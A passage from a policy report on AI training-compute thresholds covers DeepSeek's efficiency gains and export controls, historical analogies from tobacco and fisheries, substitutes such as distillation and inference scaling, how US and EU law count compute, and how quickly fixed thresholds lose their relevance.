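| Limit of four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Half the possible destinations or more | No |
| 8-bit numbers | Chip time and memory | Up to twofold in theory | No |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when running the model | Up to 93.3% of one large store | Hardly |
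| Predicting several tokens at once | Possibly training text | Not quantified | Perhaps |

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the figure for multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed.

Most of these techniques save chip time, memory or communication, which is valuable when chips are limited. A compute threshold adds no further incentive to use them, because every operation counts the same, even if it is 8-bit or had to wait for its data. A developer can therefore become much better at coping with scarce chips without moving any of its models below a threshold.

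### Whether scarcity caused the savings

Several writers treat DeepSeek as proof that the controls produced the efficiency. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for deregulating AI, claims that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes V3 and its successor R1 as evidence that China can innovate under constraint.

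DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this view some support before V3 existed, when he told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. The design of V3 also fits the H800 closely. The H800's slowed links connect chips within a server, and in use they ran at 160 gigabytes per second, 3.2 times as fast as the connections between servers. DeepSeek planned its routing around that ratio, which would have been more than twice as high on H100s. It also reduced memory use to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits each calculation across several chips and relies heavily on those links.

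But the export rule did not limit the connections between servers. These ran at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, the same as in a typical H100 cluster, and DualPipe was built to relieve the bottleneck they created. An American developer training the same network on H100s would have had much the same problem.

The saving is not clearly out of line with the existing trend either. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 came out 21 months later and used 6.4 times less compute. At the standard estimate of 3 times a year, efficiency would have risen 6.8-fold in that time. V3 was also the better model, so its true efficiency gain was larger than 6.4-fold, but the higher estimates of 6 or 10 times a year would allow for a much larger gain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the trend, though he runs a competitor and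 supports export controls.

The size of V3's saving depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Llama 3.1 405B came out only five months before V3, and an elevenfold saving in that time is faster than even MIRI's estimate of 60 times a year would predict. But Meta had built a conventional network without experts, so part of the difference reflects Meta's choice of a design that needs more compute. Liang himself thought in 2024 that Chinese developers were behind on efficiency, and estimated that they needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. If he was right, some of V3's improvement was catching up with foreign developers.

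Developers with no shortage of chips have reached similar results. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute beside its Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks:

| Model | Country | Release | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
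| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

OpenAI, which faced no export restrictions, used slightly more compute for gpt-oss-120b than DeepSeek used for R1. Its model scored slightly lower, but the difference in scores is well within the error of both. Gupta and Reddie, who oppose compute-based controls, likewise credit common techniques for the success of R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that export rules permitted.

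The later rows give more support to the idea that scarcity helps. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose by more than four points with almost no increase in compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. A developer that cannot get more chips can only improve its models by using compute more efficiently. But developers of later models could learn from earlier ones, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is little better than a guess.

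Stockpiled chips and distillation from other models further complicate the evidence. High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 A100s before the first controls took effect, and DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were legal. Its chips were therefore limited in number but hardly in speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Chinese companies also found workarounds through cloud services. The 5,000 hours given for V3's post-training exclude the compute used to train an R1 model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models too.

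The controls probably changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but there is only weak evidence that they sped up gains in algorithmic efficiency. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found much the same when they studied the effect of energy prices on home appliances.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the chip trade in 2026

DeepSeek released its next major model in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, lists 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger version, V4-Pro. These figures imply about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times as much as V3 and 3% less than the European threshold of 10^25. Estimates of compute are not precise enough to make a 3% difference meaningful, and post-training would add to the total. No evidence suggests that DeepSeek sized the run to stay under the threshold, and its supply of chips is a simpler explanation.

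V4's most striking savings are in running the model. With a million tokens of text in memory, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory to store that text. DeepSeek did this by compressing the stored text and having the model use only parts of it. It also refined its method of overlapping communication with computing, which made running the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without this method. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. In its report, DeepSeek advises chip makers against adding more link speed than a certain ratio requires, because the extra would bring little benefit.

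DeepSeek's chip shortage was most severe in serving users. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes a company notice that V4-Pro could handle only a limited number of requests because of "constraints on high-end compute." DeepSeek predicted that prices would fall sharply once Huawei's new processors shipped in volume.

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. ChinaTalk concludes, with some hedging, that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) says nobody outside the company knows the split between the two. Until that is clear, it is impossible to tell from V4 whether Chinese chips are good enough to replace the restricted ones in training.

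Scarcity also slowed DeepSeek down. According to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips, and the company had a serious training failure in mid-2025. It also put off work on image generation because it lacked chips and cash. Adapting software to unfamiliar hardware takes engineers' time away from improving algorithms.

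Meanwhile, the American limit has loosened and tightened again. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100 and calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. Under a January 2026 rule, described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, officials consider each application separately. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the US, and the chips incur a 25% tariff on the way to China.

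By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Beijing had discouraged the purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Some deliveries followed, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. Then, on 17 November, Nvidia said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping the chips (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. China therefore partly caused the 2026 shortage itself, which makes it even harder to attribute the shortage's effects to the American controls.

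Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 H200s could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about a month, but would need about eleven months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. The controls therefore allow training a model of V4's size, but make it hard to train one at the threshold while also running experiments and serving customers.

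### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind if the controls had left their developers severely short of compute, and caught up if scarcity had made those developers exceptionally efficient. The main measures compare either Chinese models with American ones or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

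| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, April 2026 | V4-Pro with the best closed models, on reasoning | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro with the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Much of the disagreement over how far V4-Pro trails American models comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek published, it looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4-Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96–97% on three competitions. It did much worse on PortBench, a private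 programming test that developers could not have prepared for, where it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On hard security challenges, it scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, but it is an American government body and so has a stake in the result.

The four-month gap reported by Epoch AI equals 8 points on its index. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months and 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap widened slightly from October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the longer lag in cyber tasks, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since R1. It cautions that both Epoch and CAISI test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

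So the lag has neither closed nor grown much over almost two years in which American developers bought far more chips. Chinese developers must have kept finding ways to do more with each chip, but a follower can do this by copying and distilling the leaders' models. The steady lag shows that a severe chip limit gained the United States months rather than years, though we can't tell from it how much faster Chinese developers would have moved with unlimited chips.

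### Supercomputers

The US tried to limit foreign access to computing power long before it restricted AI chips, to keep other governments from designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. In the 1990s it measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required export licences for those above a set limit. From 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The government then raised that limit repeatedly.

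| Year | Limit for civilian buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999, a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the lower limit of 2,000 that applied to military buyers.

Buyers also learned to build fast computers from slower parts. In the late 1980s, after the US restricted sales of Cray supercomputers to India, the Indian government set up its own development centre. By 1991 the centre had built PARAM 8000, which linked many small commercial processors. As such clusters spread, limits on single machines became less effective.

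In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, which counted only 64-bit arithmetic, the kind used in simulating nuclear weapons. It multiplied each processor's speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed to apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A single A100 would exceed that about fourfold even with the lower weight. The US control list now sets the limit at 70 trillion.

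This case offers little evidence that limits on computing make people use computing more efficiently. As far as anyone has recorded, few buyers responded by writing programs that needed less computing, because better hardware would soon be widely available. The case is more useful as a warning that regulators have to revise limits on speed as ordinary products improve.

### Fishing boats and days at sea

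Fisheries give better evidence on that point. A government that wants to protect fish would ideally limit each boat's catch, but for a long time many governments limited boats, gear or days at sea, which inspectors could count more easily.

In 1979 Canada limited British Columbia's halibut fishery to about 435 licensed boats, and it closed the fishery each year once the fleet had caught its total allowance. Crews therefore raced to catch fish before the others did, working around the clock with more hands and better gear. In the early 1980s they switched to circle hooks, which roughly doubled the catch per hook. The season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990, though the total catch did not fall.

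In 1991 the government gave each boat a share of the catch instead. Crews could no longer get more fish by catching them faster, and the season lengthened to over 200 days. Crews had raced because the catch was limited and belonged to whoever landed it first, and the number of boats had hardly mattered.

Some of the increase in catching power would have come without fishing rules. Robins, Wang and Die (1998), in *The impact of global positioning systems and plotters on fishing power in the northern prawn fishery, Australia*, estimated that boats fitted with a satellite receiver and plotter could catch 7% more, rising to 12% once skippers had learned to use them. Satellite navigation was invented for other purposes, but the rules gave skippers a further reason to buy it. Its use then weakened the rules, because catching 12% more a day almost cancels out a 12% reduction in days at sea.

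### Farmland and tobacco

From 1933 the US government tried to raise crop prices by paying or obliging farmers to plant less land. Between 1929 and 1939 the harvested cotton area fell by 45%, from 43.2 million to 23.8 million acres, but production fell by only 20% because the yield per acre rose by 45%. Farmers stopped planting their worst land, which raised the average yield without any improvement in farming, and they put more fertiliser and work into the rest. The Depression and the weather also affected these figures, so the limits explain only part of the change.

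Of these cases, tobacco comes closest to an experiment. Growers of flue-cured tobacco, the main type in cigarettes, held allotments that limited how many acres they could plant. They responded by planting more closely, using more fertiliser and adopting new varieties. Yields rose from roughly 900 pounds an acre in the late 1930s to about 2,200 in 1964. Some of the new varieties produced so much thin, flavourless leaf that in 1957 the government halved its price support for them.

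In 1965 the government added a limit on how many pounds each grower could sell. Yields fell at once and then stayed near 2,000 pounds an acre for about two decades, while corn yields rose by more than half. Growers of burley, another cigarette tobacco, switched to a limit in pounds in 1971.

The 1965 break in yields is stronger evidence than anything in the chip trade that limiting an input can raise efficiency. The same growers on the same land stopped raising their yields when they were no longer rewarded for it. Biological limits may explain part of the plateau, but they are unlikely to have set in the same year the rule changed.

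### What carries over to training compute

The tobacco grower resembles a developer under a compute cap, and the halibut fleet resembles several rival developers under the same cap. A threshold differs from a cap because developers can exceed it by meeting extra requirements. If growers could have planted extra acres by filling in a form and paying for an audit, many would have done that instead of breeding new plants.

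Limiting output worked for tobacco and halibut. For AI, this would mean basing rules on capability, but regulators can't measure what a model is able to do as directly as they can weigh a bale of tobacco. Tobacco growers who were short of land bred for pounds per acre and let quality decline. AI developers can similarly choose training data that raises benchmark scores more than general ability.

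Algorithmic efficiency is rising much faster than tobacco yields did. Yields took about 25 years to rise 2.4-fold, or under 4% a year. At 3 times a year, algorithmic efficiency rises that much in ten months. A compute cap that depended on efficiency staying constant would fail far sooner than acreage limits did, whether or not the cap made developers try harder. Because efficiency is already rising so fast, any extra effort is also harder to detect, which is one reason DeepSeek's case remains unsettled.

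Finally, a tobacco grower had to buy fertiliser for each acre and a skipper had to buy a plotter for each boat, but a better training method costs almost nothing to copy once it is published. DeepSeek released its models, its technical reports and some of its software, so American developers with many times as many chips can use the same methods. Even if scarcity in one country speeds up efficiency research, developers with plenty of chips benefit too. A method that one company finds because of a cap or chip limit can bring every other company's models further below a compute threshold.

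## What developers can use in place of training compute

Besides improving its training methods, a developer can build a capable model with less training compute by moving part of the work elsewhere. It can let the finished model reason for longer before answering, train a model on the outputs of a larger one, start from an existing model, or have other models write the training data. Compute rules leave some of this work out of the total and count some of it differently.

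Using more compute to run a model in order to train it with less is substitution rather than efficiency. Suppose two developers each halve a training run of 10^26 FLOP without losing any capability. The first has found a better way to adjust the network's parameters, which gets twice as much from each training FLOP and adds no computation later. The second has taught its model to reason at length, so every answer now takes several times as many operations. Their training compute is the same, but the second developer has shifted some of its computing from training to answering users.

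A developer could use a substitute to stay below a threshold, but most developers use them to cut costs or improve their products.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, released in August 2025, each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

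The explanation lies in post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training was such a small part of the total. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round figures:

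| Method | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning techniques, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold cut in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

Part of this saving is ordinary efficiency, since the new techniques got more from each training operation. But some of the computing moved outside the final training run. Reasoning models use more inference compute for each answer, and OpenAI had to run many experiments to make the techniques work. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put the company's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. Epoch AI's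 *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments already used more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than anything else, including training runs and serving users.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

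Smaller models are also cheaper to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for the earlier GPT-4o. Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs influenced OpenAI, which could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one instead.

None of these reasons involves a compute threshold. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after GPT-5 came out, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP puts the model well above the European threshold. Still, the choice appears to have kept GPT-5 below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model that continued the old trend would have needed about ten times that amount for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

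Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Tripling it from there would double total training compute, so developers could no longer expand post-training with little extra compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

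### More inference compute

A language model performs roughly the same number of operations for each token it writes, so an answer ten times as long takes about ten times the compute. A reasoning model uses the extra text to break a problem into steps, catch mistakes and try other approaches. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with both post-training compute and inference compute. Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, reproduces the charts.

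*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gave the first widely used estimate of this trade-off, before reasoning models existed. It estimated that a developer could cut training compute by about 90% by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute, though the rate varied a lot between subjects and between the several techniques studied.

More recent models show a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the best models at different levels of training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens of output, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The paper, however, gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold.

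Inference compute probably increases less than the number of tokens, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs fewer operations per token. If a developer cuts training compute to a tenth by shrinking the network and the training text by the same factor, the model has about a third of the parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens then takes about 4.5 times the inference compute.

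Whether it is worthwhile to use less compute in training and more for each answer depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer can either train a model with 10^26 FLOP and use 4 × 10^14 FLOP per answer, or train one with 10^25 FLOP and use ten times as much per answer to get the same quality (these figures are invented). The smaller training run saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but each answer takes an extra 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP, which cancels the saving after 25 billion answers. A chatbot that gives 500 million answers a day would reach that point in 50 days, while a company that uses the model only for its own research might never reach it.

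Developers with many users often train a smaller network on more text, which uses extra training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that networks are shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size the Chinchilla team's rule recommends. He cites an estimate that the smallest practical network is about 30% of the recommended size.

Inference compute is also a limited substitute for training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any given number. Newer models can generally reason for longer before their scores stop rising. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says the trade-off works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

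The gain from extra reasoning also depends on the task. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, and both models can reason at different lengths. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service with software tools, the smaller model gained more. The comparison uses only two reasoning settings per model, but it fits a wider pattern in which extra reasoning helps small models most on easier tasks and is a poor replacement for training on hard ones.

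These results come mainly from science and mathematics benchmarks, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling, where a model attempts the same question many times and a program or another model picks the best attempt. Repeated sampling could extend the gains, especially on problems whose answers are easy to check.

A threshold on training compute imposes no legal duties on inference, but a chip limit restricts inference too, because developers need the same chips to run their models. DeepSeek, for example, has had difficulty serving V4-Pro. Longer reasoning is therefore a much less attractive substitute for training compute when a developer is short of chips.

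### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. The student can train on text the teacher generates. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also train on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These carry more information than the chosen token alone, because they show which alternatives were nearly as probable.

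Companies use distillation mainly to get a faster and cheaper version of a model they already have. But somebody must train the teacher model first, and the student often loses some of the teacher's ability, particularly on subjects that the training examples do not cover. A developer that already has the most capable model has no better teacher to copy.

The compute attributed to a distilled model depends heavily on which steps are counted. In a hypothetical example, a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, then uses the teacher to generate a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including the trillion from the teacher.

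| Operations included | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training the student and writing its data | 10^24 FLOP |
| Both, plus training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |

Only the last total exceeds the European or American threshold for the most capable models. Including the teacher's compute accounts for the source of much of the student's ability. It would also cover every small model that learned from that teacher, however weak, and count the same operations once for each student. A law that excludes the teacher's compute from the student's total still covers the teacher itself, but it may not cover a student that does nearly as well on some tasks.

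### Building on an existing model

A developer can also start from a finished model and train it further, either on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning. Many companies make specialised products this way, especially from open-weight models, and it takes very little compute compared with pre-training.

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion more tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about one 15,000th of the original compute. A company that does this needs so little compute because it is building on Meta's training run, not because it has found a more efficient way to train a model of that size.

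Fine-tuning can produce large gains in a particular field. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which institutions quickly changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. It does not name the institutions or give measurements, so these reports are lawyers' impressions from practice rather than experimental evidence.

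The abilities a developer can add this way depend on the starting model. A few thousand examples can teach a model to write legal summaries if it already knows something about law, but they cannot replace the broad knowledge a model gains from training on trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning also requires the developer to score the model's attempts, which is straightforward for a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a test, but much harder for a business strategy.

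### Better and synthetic data

Choosing better training text is mostly an efficiency gain, since the model learns more from each training FLOP. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that such gains have been large. Synthetic data, which other models write, is partly a substitute for training compute, because a developer uses inference compute to produce the data so that it can use less compute for training.

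A common method is to have a model write several solutions to each problem, check them automatically and train a new model on those that pass. If one attempt in ten passes, the developer discards about nine tenths of the generated text. The data may still be worth generating, since a model can learn more from a worked solution than from an average web page. But the new model also trains on any errors that the check misses, and a developer that relies on checkable problems will improve its models faster at mathematics and code than at other tasks.

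Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend largely on whether developers use the extra inference compute in deployment, to answer customers, or as part of a more complex training programme. In training, a model could reason at length to produce unusually good answers, and developers could train a new model of similar size to give those answers directly. The new model could then reason at length to produce still better ones.

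Something similar worked for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its network would have picked without search, then trained the network to predict those moves. The improved network then made the next search more effective. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and it is uncertain how well the method works on tasks without them.

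Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist, though public data cannot show whether developers are running one. Smaller networks make it cheaper to generate text, and the cost of running the Artificial Analysis tests at a given score has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. That rate is very uncertain. Using a weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, while leaving out one group of models distorted by the high price of o1 reduces the rate to 27. Even at 27, training data of a given quality would become much cheaper to produce each year.

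### How the laws count this work

California and New York count compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. The copy of SB 53 in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also lists reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, uses the same wording. A developer that shifts compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning therefore lowers its count only if its total compute falls, as it apparently did with GPT-5.

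Neither definition mentions compute used for synthetic data or experiments. The definitions are also unclear about companies that modify somebody else's model. The original training run counts towards a model's total, so a fine-tuned copy of a model above 10^26 operations would itself be a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power to train a frontier model. On the most natural reading, a company that only did the fine-tuning doesn't meet this condition and has none of a frontier developer's duties.

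New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. That amount buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices, or about 3 × 10^24 at the price DeepSeek gave for V3. The law would therefore have applied to distilled models with as little as a fourteenth or a thirtieth of the compute in its main threshold, depending on the price used.

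The March 2026 amendment removed that provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law leaves distilled models out of the definition of frontier models. A distilled model still meets the definition if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations.

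The European guidelines count more kinds of compute, including pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other compute that improves a model's capabilities, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In the distillation example above, the company would have to include the 4 × 10^23 FLOP its teacher model used to generate the data.

Some in the industry objected to this before the Commission adopted the guidelines. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that there is no direct connection between the compute used to generate synthetic data and the data in the final training mixture, since developers are unlikely to keep a whole generated dataset. This is a fair point about record-keeping but a less persuasive reason to count none of that compute, because generating the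 discarded data was part of finding the good data.

The EU applies a separate test to companies that modify another company's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company becomes a provider, with its own legal duties, only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

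This is a high bar. To pass it with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a company would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens. Post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, which is a quarter of the compute used for the rest of its training, so a company that did the same post-training on another developer's model would have fallen short of one third. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the limit. The rule protects small firms from duties meant for large developers, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification has changed what the model can do.

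A modifier that exceeds the limit usually has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the developer later does to its own model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's lifecycle.

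| Compute used for | California and New York | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Modifying another company's model | Counts towards the model's total | Brings duties above one third of the original compute |
| Answering users | Does not count | Does not count |

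The clearest gap in the rules is the compute used to answer users. *Beyond Training* surveyed the AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code for advanced AI, and found that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. The state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries to the authorities, normally every three months, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model below that threshold can use any amount of inference compute without coming under either law.

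## How a fixed threshold stops matching the risk it was set for

A fixed threshold becomes too high when better algorithms and substitutes for training compute let developers train a model with a dangerous capability without reaching it. The same threshold can also be too low at the same time, because cheaper chips and bigger budgets push many ordinary models above it, and regulators and developers then spend their time on models that pose little risk.

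### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes N FLOP today, that the threshold is T, and that algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g each year. After t years the capability takes N/g^t FLOP. The threshold stops catching it once that amount falls to T, which happens when

t = ln(N/T) / ln(g)

If training a model with the capability now takes ten times the threshold compute, and efficiency triples each year, it will take only the threshold amount after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, years. The table uses the standard figure of 3 times a year for pre-training, the estimate of 6 times a year for the most capable models, and the two ends of MIRI's range for catch-up progress.

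| Efficiency gain per year | Capability needs 10 times the threshold | Capability needs 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A large margin adds little time, because each tenfold increase in the margin adds the same number of years. Mistakes about N also change the result fairly little, which helps because nobody can say how much compute a capability needs until a developer has trained a model that has it. If the true N is three times the regulator's guess, the threshold lasts a year longer if algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 each year, and about three months longer if it grows by a factor of 60.

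The European threshold gives a rough test of the formula. Heim and Koessler reason that a regulator should choose 10^25 FLOP only after concluding that models like GPT-4 need regulation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only 2.1 times the threshold. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, other developers could have trained an equally good model below the threshold about eight months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. DeepSeek did so by December 2024 at the latest, when it released V3, a better model trained with a third of the threshold compute. By the time the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a developer could match GPT-4 with well under 10^25 FLOP. This did little harm if Transformer is right that models at GPT-4's level cannot design bioweapons, but it would matter much more for a capability that was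 dangerous in itself.

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in every run. If gains are smaller at small scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, progress slows as the required run shrinks, and the threshold lasts longer. Suppose efficiency rises threefold a year for runs of 10^26 FLOP but only twofold for runs of 10^25, with the logarithm of the yearly factor falling steadily in between. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today then reaches a threshold of 10^25 after

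ln(10) × ln(ln 3 / ln 2) / (ln 3 − ln 2) ≈ 2.6 years

instead of 2.1. That drop in the rate is deliberately steep. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply gains of about 2.1 times a year at 10^22 FLOP and 1.3 times at 10^16, a change spread over six orders of magnitude. Over a single order of magnitude, the scale effect would add only a month or two.

Substitutes for training compute have a larger effect in the other direction. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut training compute by 90% by using more inference compute. That developer could stay below the threshold today and still match the capability of a model trained with ten times the threshold's compute.

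### How many models exceed the thresholds

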